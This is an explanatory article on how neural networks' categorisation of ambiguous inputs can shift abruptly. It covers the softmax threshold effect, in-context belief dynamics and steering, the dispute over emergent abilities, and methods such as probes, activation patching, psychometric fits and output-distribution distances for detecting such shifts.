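# Abrupt shifts in how neural networks categorise ambiguous inputs, and how to detect them

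## What counts as an abrupt shift in categorisation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic using large sets of examples. Many networks assign categories to their inputs. An abrupt shift in categorisation is a sharp change of category that follows a small change in the input, the context around it or the network's training. Ambiguous inputs, which support two or more categories or readings, are a natural place to look for such shifts because a small change can be enough to alter the category the network assigns.

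The best-known ambiguous input is a drawing that appeared in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* in October 1892. It shows a head with two long shapes sticking out, which can be seen as the bill of a duck facing left or the ears of a rabbit facing right. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow used the drawing in 1899 to argue that seeing depends on the observer as well as the object, and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous.

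Text can be ambiguous in much the same way. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". "The bill" may be what the politician signed, or it may start a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was popular". The next token usually shows which reading is right, since a comma fits the first and "was" fits the second. With "rejected" in place of "signed", only the comma makes sense, because "rejected" needs an object. With "arrived", only "was" makes sense. Linguists use the term "garden path sentence" for a sentence that leads the reader towards one structure but turns out to have another.

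### How people experience ambiguity

People looking at an ambiguous picture generally see one interpretation at a time, and the interpretation changes even though the picture does not. In *Frequency-specific neural signatures of perceptual content and perceptual stability*, Hardstone, Flounders and colleagues (2022) showed 18 people two ambiguous figures for 60 seconds at a time. One was the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube with two possible front faces, and the other was a shape that can be seen as a vase or two faces in profile. The viewers pressed buttons to report what they saw. On average, each interpretation took up more than a quarter of the viewing time, and people were unsure for less than a tenth of it. When the experimenters altered the pictures to favour one interpretation, the switching largely stopped.

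Psychologists call this bistable perception. The review *Perceptual Awareness and Its Relationship with Consciousness* adds that viewers usually see one reading or the other rather than an average of the two, apart from brief mixtures during a transition, and that switches happen even against the viewer's will. According to *Bi-Stable Perception*, eye movements make a switch more likely but cannot be the only cause, because switching continues when people hold their gaze still.

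All this applies mostly to people who already know that there is a second reading. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures* (Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which adults who had no hint that a figure was ambiguous rarely reversed it, and only about half found the second reading once they were told that one existed. With garden path sentences, readers slow down at the word that rules out the structure they had assumed, rather than flipping back and forth between readings.

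### From input to answer

A network represents its input as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and usually applies some simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. At the end comes one raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. To convert the logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For two categories this gives

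$$\frac{p(\text{duck})}{p(\text{rabbit})} = e^{\,z_{\text{duck}} - z_{\text{rabbit}}}$$

where *z* stands for a logit. Only the logit difference matters to the balance between the two: adding ten to both scores changes nothing. If the difference is 1 and there are no other candidates, "duck" gets about 73 per cent and "rabbit" 27.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation in terms of a residual stream. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at its position. Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. An attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a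 feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which leaves out some rescaling steps, layer *l* computes

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the politician sentence, the final position is "bill", so any information that affects the choice between a comma and "was" has to reach the stream there by the end of the last layer.

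Transformers are unusually convenient to study because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers contributed, so a researcher can ask how much each part pushed towards one answer or the other. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a cue that comes after an ambiguous word cannot change the activations at that word, only those at later positions.

Vision-language models add a second network, a vision encoder, which cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A small learned converter turns these vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words. How the model categorises a picture could therefore depend on the encoder, the language model or both.

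### What the experimenter varies

A person staring at the Necker cube sees it switch between interpretations even though the picture stays the same. An ordinary transformer gives the same logits each time it receives the same picture and question. Its wording may still vary, because many systems pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, but Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) point out in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* that such variation would not by itself amount to human-like switching. To study a shift in a network, the experimenter normally has to vary some quantity, called the control parameter.

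The most direct choice is to vary the input itself. Takatsuki and colleagues rotated the duck-rabbit one degree at a time, and others have blended one picture into another. Another option is to keep the ambiguous item fixed and vary its context, for instance by adding the hint "It starts with 'r'" to the question or by putting more sentences before a word. Strictly, context is input too, so the distinction between the item and its context is a practical one.

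In recurrent networks, which feed their own previous state back in at every step, time is a control parameter. The state can keep changing even when the input is constant, so the category may change without any external change. This set-up is the closest to a person looking at the Necker cube. The remaining case is training, where the weights change while the input and context stay fixed. The experimenter shows the same picture to copies of the network saved at successive points in training. A shift between two copies reflects a change during training rather than within a single run.

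### Threshold crossing, readout change and reorganisation

Suppose the answer flips from "duck" to "rabbit". At least three quite different things may have happened inside.

In a **threshold crossing**, the internal evidence changes gradually and passes the point where the other category wins. For example, a network might classify a drawing as someone turns it two degrees at a time, with logit differences in favour of "duck" of 1.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. The answer changes to "rabbit" when the difference becomes negative, but that step is 0.6, the same size as the others. If this explanation is right, measurements inside the network should drift by similar amounts before, during and after the flip, and no layer should show a sudden change that coincides with it.

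In a **readout change**, the earlier representations stay the same but later layers select from them differently. Suppose a captioning network receives the duck-rabbit picture followed by either "On the pond there is a" or "In the burrow there is a". In both runs, the activations for the picture contain equally strong signals for a bill and for ears. The later layers carry the bill signal forward after "pond" and the ear signal after "burrow". The early layers should therefore not differ between the runs, and both readings should be recoverable from them, but the runs should diverge at some later point. Exchanging the later activations between runs should swap the answers, while exchanging the early ones should have no effect. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) reports a real case that comes close, in which a vision encoder had features for both readings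 active while the caption often gave only one.

**Reorganisation** is a change in how internal representations relate to one another, where later computation uses the changed relations. In an invented example, a network sorts coloured shapes after seeing a few examples. A red square is ambiguous because it belongs with a red circle when sorting by colour and with a blue square when sorting by shape. After examples sorted by colour, the network's vector for the red square is at distance 1 from the red circle's and 3 from the blue square's. After examples sorted by shape, these distances are swapped, and the blue circle's vector has moved away from the blue square's and next to the red circle's. Later layers group each object with its nearest neighbour, so the red square changes category.

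An abrupt shift should change the distances between many inputs at once. If only the red square had moved, that would be an ordinary displacement. An experimenter can't distinguish the two using one ambiguous picture, and needs to compare the distances between many inputs before and after the change. Distances can also change without affecting later processing, so the definition includes a causal requirement that restoring the old arrangement should restore the old answer.

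In practice, these explanations can overlap or be hard to tell apart. A reorganisation can be gradual. The two distances for the red square could move towards each other over a hundred examples, with the answer flipping when they meet at 2, which would combine a reorganisation with a threshold crossing. A readout change can also be mistaken for a reorganisation. If layer 12 is identical in two runs but layer 13 passes on different information, all later layers will look different, and a researcher who examined only layer 20 could make this mistake. Anyone claiming either kind of change has to say which layers stayed the same and which did not.

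### Abrupt compared with what?

A change of label, such as from "duck" to "rabbit", is not by itself evidence of an abrupt shift, because there is no label in between. Researchers therefore measure quantities that can take intermediate values, such as probabilities and logit differences. Whether these appear to change abruptly or gradually depends on how finely the experimenter samples. Suppose the probability of "duck" falls from 90 to 10 per cent over two degrees of rotation. An experimenter who rotates the picture in ten-degree steps will see a sudden drop, while one who uses steps of a tenth of a degree will record a slope with about twenty points on it.

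An experiment with people illustrates the problem. Rafetseder and colleagues showed 66 children aged three to five and 76 adults sequences of 15 drawings in which one animal gradually became another, such as a duck and a rabbit. The eighth drawing was the most ambiguous. On average, adults first named the new animal at picture 8.4 and children at picture 12.0. Each viewer's first report of the new animal has to fall on a particular picture, so the switch can look abrupt even though a finer series might have shown a stretch of wavering. Averaging can instead make abrupt switches look gradual. The adults' switching points had a standard deviation of nearly two pictures, so even if each adult switched sharply, the group curve would be smooth. The same thing happens when researchers average a network's responses over many images.

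Whether a shift looks abrupt also depends on the units and scale used to measure it. Equal steps in degrees or pixel values may not be equal steps for the network, because its first layers may respond strongly to one small change and hardly at all to the next. Similarly, a change that takes 1,000 training steps looks instantaneous on a graph of 500,000 steps and slow on a graph of 2,000. The smallest possible addition to a text is one token, but an experimenter can create intermediate points by blending the activations that two different words produce.

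It follows that abruptness in the answers and abruptness in the interior need separate measurements. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) does this for visual systems given increasingly degraded images. At each level of degradation *k*, the study compares a table of the dissimilarities between internal responses (RDM, for representational dissimilarity matrix) with the table for undistorted images:

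$$\delta_k = 1 - \text{Spearman}(\text{RDM}_k, \text{RDM}_{\text{baseline}})$$

The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two tables agree in rank order, so δ is near zero while the internal relations are intact and grows as they break down. Fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to δ gives the steepness of the internal change. A separate index measures how abruptly behaviour changed as the distortion increased. After the study controlled for accuracy, this behavioural index did not predict the internal steepness at any depth. The images were degraded rather than ambiguous, and failing to find a correlation (all corrected p-values were above 0.07) is weaker evidence than showing independence. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a sudden internal change from a steep response curve.

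### Tools for looking inside

Three of the standard tools observe. They take activations from a run and leave the run itself alone.

A **probe** is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a frozen network's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on clear ducks and clear rabbits, then apply it to the duck-rabbit at every layer. If the probe succeeds, the information can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use it.

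The **logit lens** treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the hidden state, then looking at the resulting scores. For the politician sentence, this would give a probability for the comma and for "was" at each layer. The method needs no extra training, but it assumes that middle layers encode words in roughly the same way as the last layer.

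A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero for any given input. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and can then check whether features for both readings of an ambiguous input are active at once.

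A newer group of tools describes activations in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists several, including natural language autoencoders, in which an auxiliary model learns to describe activations in text from which they can be reconstructed. These tools also observe activations rather than change them.

The other two standard tools intervene in the computation as it runs. **Activation patching** uses two runs, for example one on the "rejected" sentence and one on the "arrived" sentence. The researcher copies one component's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes, usually by the change in the logit difference. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the answer depends on the difference between the sentences.

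**Steering** adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to push its output towards a category. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations for many inputs of one kind and subtract the average for the other kind. The researcher then multiplies this vector by a strength α and adds it to the residual stream. The strength α also serves as a control parameter inside the network, and it can be increased in arbitrarily small steps, whereas an edit to the input text must change at least one token.

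Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from probes as weak, from the logit lens as only correlational, and from patching as strong, but they warn that interventions can introduce artefacts of their own. The difference matters considerably for the three explanations, because observation can show that early layers stayed the same or that distances between representations changed, but only an intervention can test whether later computation uses the new arrangement.

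All of these tools need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest systems of late 2026 generally do not give outsiders. Hanna and Mueller worked with Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, open language models with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), partly because sparse autoencoders for them were already public. Takatsuki and colleagues did their main internal analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Most of what researchers know about what happens inside a model during a categorical shift comes from models in this size range.

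## Can a gradual change inside a network produce a sudden change in its answer?

It can, and the softmax function at the end of the network is enough to do it. Suppose an experimenter morphs a drawing of a duck into a drawing of a rabbit, and let *d* be the logit for "rabbit" minus the logit for "duck". If the network has no other candidates, the softmax gives

$$p(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

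The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, whose graph is S-shaped. It is steepest at *d* = 0, where a change of 0.1 in *d* moves the probability by about 2.5 percentage points. At *d* = 8 the same change moves it by about three thousandths of a point. The probability is 10 per cent at *d* = −2.20 and 90 per cent at *d* = +2.20, so moving between them always takes a change of 4.39 in the logit difference.

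How sudden this looks depends on how fast *d* covers that distance. If *d* moves evenly from −10 to +10 over 100 steps of the morph, each step adds 0.2 and the transition takes 22 steps. The probability of "rabbit" rises from only 0.005 to 10 per cent during the first 39 steps, and from 90 to 99.995 per cent during the last 39. If *d* instead runs from −50 to +50 over the same 100 steps, each step adds 1 and the transition takes about 4 steps. Within each morph, the logit difference changes by the same amount at every step, including the step where the answer flips.

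Training tends to produce the steeper kind of curve. A larger logit difference on clear ducks and clear rabbits always lowers the usual training loss, so the difference can keep growing long after the network gets every clear picture right. The logit difference then has to cross the middle faster as the duck is morphed into the rabbit.

The way researchers collect answers can also sharpen the curve. If they record only the top answer, the S becomes a step at *d* = 0, however gradually the probability rises. If they sample answers, the result depends on the temperature *T*, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. The probability becomes the sigmoid of *d/T*, and the transition requires a change in *d* of 4.39 × *T*. With the same network and pictures, the transition in the gentler of the two morphs takes 44 steps at a temperature of 2, 11 steps at 0.5 and about 2 at 0.1. Researchers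 can avoid this problem by plotting *d* itself. If they have only probabilities, they can recover *d* by calculating the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

### When a category has more than one word

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, and several of them may name the same category, which matters when the control parameter is steering strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the effect of steering strength for a simplified transformer and then checked the predictions on eleven language models. In their theory, the total probability of the target concept rises along a sigmoid as steering gets stronger, but the probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall.

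An invented example shows why. The logits start at 6 for "duck", 3 for "rabbit" and 0 for "hare", and each unit of steering adds nothing to "duck", 1 to "rabbit" and 2 to "hare", so all three follow straight lines. The probability of "rabbit" starts at 5 per cent, reaches 33 per cent at strength 3, and is back at 5 per cent at strength 6, because "hare" has overtaken it. The combined probability of "rabbit" and "hare" rises from 5 to 67 to 99.8 per cent. Someone who tracked only the word "rabbit" would report that the model briefly moved towards the rabbit reading and then away from it, when the shift to that reading was nearly complete.

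### Evidence that accumulates over a context

In a morph, the experimenter controls how fast the input changes. When the control parameter is the amount of context, the speed of change depends on how much the model infers from each new piece of context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for this in in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

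One of their tasks uses sentences from financial news, each labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The experimenters rotate the labels, so that each kind of sentence consistently carries the label that belongs to another. After seeing examples labelled this way, the model has to label a new sentence. Even a clear sentence now has two defensible labels, the ordinary one and the one the examples imply. The quantity of interest is *p*, the probability the model assigns to the rotated label.

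The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of one hypothesis over another, after seeing some data, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the first hypothesis predicts the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, which is negative if the model gives the ordinary labels higher probability before any examples. *N* is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they carry, and α sets how steeply later examples lose value. If α is 0, every example counts the same. The exponent 1 − α comes from an earlier observation that a model's error on the *n*-th example in a context falls roughly as *n* to the power −α. Adding up such terms over *N* examples gives a total proportional to *N* to the power 1 − α.

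The last term represents the effect of steering at strength *m*. If the concept "labels are rotated" corresponds to a direction in the activations, and later layers in effect score the concept by how far the activations extend along it, then adding *m* units of that direction raises the score in proportion to *m*. In Bayesian terms, steering shifts the prior, because the change in score does not depend on the examples.

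With *b* = −4, γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 0.5√*N*, which reaches zero at *N* = 64. The last column of the table includes enough steering to raise the log odds by 1.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of rotated label | Probability with steering of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
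| 100 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 144 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

One unit of steering moves the crossing point from 64 examples to 36. A second unit would move it to 16, and one unit in the opposite direction would move it from 64 to 100. Equal steps in steering move the crossing point by unequal numbers of examples. Near the crossing point, a modest change in either steering or context is enough to change the preferred label.

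The transition in this example is not especially abrupt. It goes from 10 per cent at about 13 examples to 90 per cent at about 154. With α = 0, and γ reset to keep the crossing at 64, it would run from 29 to 99, so discounting later examples roughly doubles the length of the transition. Researchers often plot such curves against the logarithm of the number of examples, which makes the change look more sudden because it compresses the long upper half of the transition.

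### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues did most of their testing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Their main data were five sets of yes-or-no questions. For each set they used 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly drawn contexts at each length. They repeated this at 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages per set, and fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α. To test the fit, they left out blocks of neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the probabilities at those strengths from the rest of the data. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at *r* = 0.98, averaged over the five sets. In the rotated-label task, the answers changed only after many more examples, but the correlation was still 0.96.

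The result also holds for other models. Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B gave correlations of 0.97 or 0.98, although the Llama model switched after only a few examples. The formula did less well (*r* = 0.87) on answers that the model favoured from the start.

The correlation of 0.98 is slightly weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. Much of the data lies on long plateaus near a probability of 1, and any curve that gets the plateaus right will correlate well. The test also held out steering strengths but not context lengths, so the formula mostly had to interpolate between strengths it had been fitted to, and did not have to predict the effect of a longer context. Predicting the number of examples at which the crossing occurs is a more demanding test, and there the correlations were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

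The formula fails when steering exceeds a certain strength, which differs between datasets. Beyond that point, the probability drifts back towards one half even with a very long context. In one small model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength. Most contexts are also less regular than a list of uniform examples. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read stories and rated after each sentence how happy or sad the story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. One sentence of a story may carry far more evidence than the previous ten, so the number of sentences is a poor measure of how much evidence has arrived and gives a formula in *N* little useful information.

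### The dispute over sudden abilities

A broader version of the same question arose about scale, where the control parameter is the size of the model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply.

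Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring could create the jump. Suppose the probability of getting each digit right rises smoothly with model size, and a five-digit answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the score is the single-digit probability to the fifth power. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

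"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which mark each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. The paper also reports "emergent" abilities in small vision networks, produced by choosing a suitably harsh metric.

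This explains some of the jumps, but later work has shown that it does not explain all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On four benchmarks of exam questions and word problems, all three models stayed at chance until their average error in predicting the training text fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two exam benchmarks, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct option, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and found the same threshold. The onset was sharp, but the improvement after it was gradual. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also argues that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, keep their jumps under other metrics.

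The competing answers are part of the reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each stage in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a benchmark of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total for the available options, this was true for only 40 per cent. The probabilities of the wrong options were also changing, in ways that compute did not predict well. Replacing accuracy with a smoother score did not fix this. Similarly, with an ambiguous picture, the evidence for "rabbit" may rise steadily while the logit difference jumps because the evidence for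 "duck" has changed. Plotting the two logits separately, as well as their difference, can reveal this.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a jump that depends on chance but still appears with a continuous metric. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model with 80 different random seeds and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above guessing level. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. In related experiments with small networks trained to add, the share of successful runs rose smoothly with network size, even though looking at only one run for each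 size could show a sudden jump.

As of November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, including sharp transitions in internal representations during a single training run. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. They also describe a case in which many small components of a network each developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition, so a gradual change can cause a sudden one that isn't due to the metric.

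### What a good sigmoid fit leaves open

The softmax produces a sigmoid whenever the logit difference changes roughly linearly and passes through zero. A good sigmoid fit therefore shows that the difference changed this way, but not what caused the change. A threshold crossing, a gradual readout change and a gradual reorganisation could all produce identical probabilities.

Averaging can make sharp switches look gradual, which makes the curve an even less reliable guide to the mechanism. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* raises this problem for the learning curves of people and animals, and it applies here too, because the belief-dynamics formula describes averages over 100 contexts. An average of 0.5 at 64 examples might mean that the model was undecided in every context, or that it was certain of one label in half of them and of the other label in the rest. The individual logit differences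 would distinguish the two, since they would cluster around zero in the first case and lie far from zero on both sides in the second. Overall loss curves can also hide sudden changes during training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a model's training loss by example and by direction of weight change, and found abrupt improvements in stretches where the overall curve was flat.

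The Bayesian wording needs the same caution. Under strict Bayesian updating on independent examples, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples. Language models do not behave that way, so the formula includes the discount α. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a more basic requirement. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. They found violations of this rule in language models, and also found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. The formula can still summarise the answers accurately, even if it does not describe how the model produces them.

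Steering provides information that a curve fitted to answers lacks, because it intervenes in the activations. If the same push along a given direction shifts the log odds equally after 5 examples and after 50, the model's response to that direction has stayed roughly constant as the context grew. But steering worked well at only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the earlier and later layers gather and use the evidence.

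One of their side experiments suggests that the formula could fit well and still miss a sudden change inside the network. On one of the five question sets, they recomputed the steering direction after contexts of different lengths. Its similarity to the original direction, computed with no examples, dropped suddenly once the context contained an example, while its similarity to the direction at 128 examples rose only slowly. The drop may reflect only the change from a bare question to a prompt with examples. Still, the formula fitted the answers closely even though it has no term for a change in direction.

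## How can a shift be located from outputs alone?

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can still find where the category changes and how steep the change is. Outside researchers usually have only this kind of access to the strongest commercial models. With open models, testing outputs is a sensible first step because it shows which inputs are worth examining layer by layer.

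The experimenter first chooses a control parameter to vary, such as the rotation angle of the duck-rabbit. A coarse sweep finds the region where the answer changes, and a finer sweep measures several points within the transition. At each point the experimenter records the probability of every relevant answer, including answers such as "both" or "a drawing". If the provider returns only text, the experimenter has to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. At a true probability of 50 per cent, 100 samples give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 30 samples give about 9.

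### Fitting a psychometric function

The next step is to fit a psychometric function, which gives the probability of one answer at each value *x* of the control parameter. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, use the general form

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

where *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two constants inside *F* set its position and steepness, γ is the floor of the whole curve, and 1 − λ is its ceiling. The numbers to report are the midpoint, where *F* is 0.5, and the slope at that point.

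Fixing λ at zero can badly distort the slope. In Wichmann and Hill's example, a person does a visual detection task at six levels of difficulty, with 50 trials at each. One wrong answer at the easiest level, perhaps because of a blink, cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. Such an error is almost impossible under a curve that has to reach 1, so the fitted curve becomes flatter to accommodate it. With λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062. A network may also give a few per cent of its probability to odd answers, even for a clear duck, and fixing λ at zero could then make an abrupt shift look gradual.

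Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, fitted such curves to responses to pictures that blend ducks and rabbits. They made 300 pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion by mixing its numerical encodings of "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the rabbit's share set to one of five values from 0.3 to 0.7. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose a label, and eight image classifiers processed the same pictures. At one typical generator setting, people switched to "rabbit" at a share of 0.469, and the classifier ViT-B/16 switched at 0.435. The slopes were 6.35 for people and 9.20 for the classifier.

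If λ is close to zero, those slopes mean that the classifier went from 10 to 90 per cent "rabbit" as the mixture changed by about 0.12, and people did so over about 0.17. The pictures were 0.1 apart, so the classifier's transition spans little more than one step. That spacing is enough to locate the midpoint but not to show the shape of the curve. The slopes may also be unreliable, because most of the printed estimates lie above their own 95 per cent intervals.

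Wichmann and Hill use the bootstrap in *The Psychometric Function II* to obtain intervals for the midpoint and slope. The bootstrap refits the curve to many simulated datasets and measures how much the results vary. With a network, the experimenter has to decide what should vary. Hu and colleagues turned each classifier into 19 simulated participants by tossing a weighted coin for every picture. All 19 share the same probabilities, so adding more would narrow the interval without adding information about the network. Resampling the pictures would show how much the midpoint depends on which pictures were used. Huang (2026) resamples moral dilemmas this way in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study made 1.35 million calls to commercial models, but its intervals come from resampling at most 18 dilemmas.

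### Comparing the outputs on either side of a point

A psychometric function requires the experimenter to choose the categories in advance. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that does not. For each candidate point halfway between two sampled values, they average the model's output distributions at the *L* nearest values on the left, do the same on the right, and measure the distance between the two averages. Peaks in this distance mark possible shifts. One suitable measure is the total variation distance:

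$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P_{\text{left}}(y)-P_{\text{right}}(y)\right|$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. Suppose "duck", "rabbit" and "bird" have average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the left and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the right. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the distance is half their sum, 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

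There are too many possible ten-token texts to list, so Arnold and colleagues estimated the distance from a sample of texts and the probabilities the model assigned to them. In the experiments with numbers described below, they generated 10,280 texts for each value. They mostly report a related measure, the linear dissimilarity, which also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well an ideal classifier could identify which side a text came from.

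The window length *L* determines what kind of change stands out. The table gives total variation distances for three invented series with two possible answers.

| Series | Probability of "duck" at eight successive points | Highest distance, *L* = 1 | Highest distance, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Single outlier | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
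| Steady drift | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The outlier produces as high a peak as the lasting shift when *L* = 1, but its peak mostly disappears when *L* = 3. The drift gives the same distance at every point, so it has no peak at either setting. However, a long window also widens the peaks and can merge two shifts that lie close together.

When *L* is 1 and the step δ between sampled values is very small, smooth distances such as the linear dissimilarity become proportional to δ² times the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. (Total variation has a kink at zero and shrinks in proportion to δ itself.) For two answers with logit difference *d*, the Fisher information is

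$$\mathcal{F}(x) = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}x}\right)^2$$

If *d* rises by 1 per unit of *x* everywhere, this measure is 0.25 where the answers are tied and 0.018 where *d* is 4. It is about fourteen times higher at the tie, so an ordinary threshold crossing is enough to produce a peak.

### Two shifts in response to numbers

Arnold and colleagues first tested the method on a prompt with an obvious place for a shift: "T is larger than 42. True or False?", where T is a whole number. The instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models, which had extra training to follow requests, gave a clear peak at 42. The base models, which were trained only to continue text and included Mistral, Llama 3 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, gave no peak. Arnold and colleagues interpret this to mean that the instruction-tuned models seem able to order integers and the base models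 do not.

The distances alone support a weaker conclusion. They have no sign, so a model that got every comparison wrong would produce the same peak. A base model's curve might also be flat because the model continued the prompt with another quiz question instead of answering, not because it could not compare. Reading a few outputs from each side of 42 would help with both problems. This is a general drawback of not choosing categories beforehand, because the method finds a change without identifying what changed.

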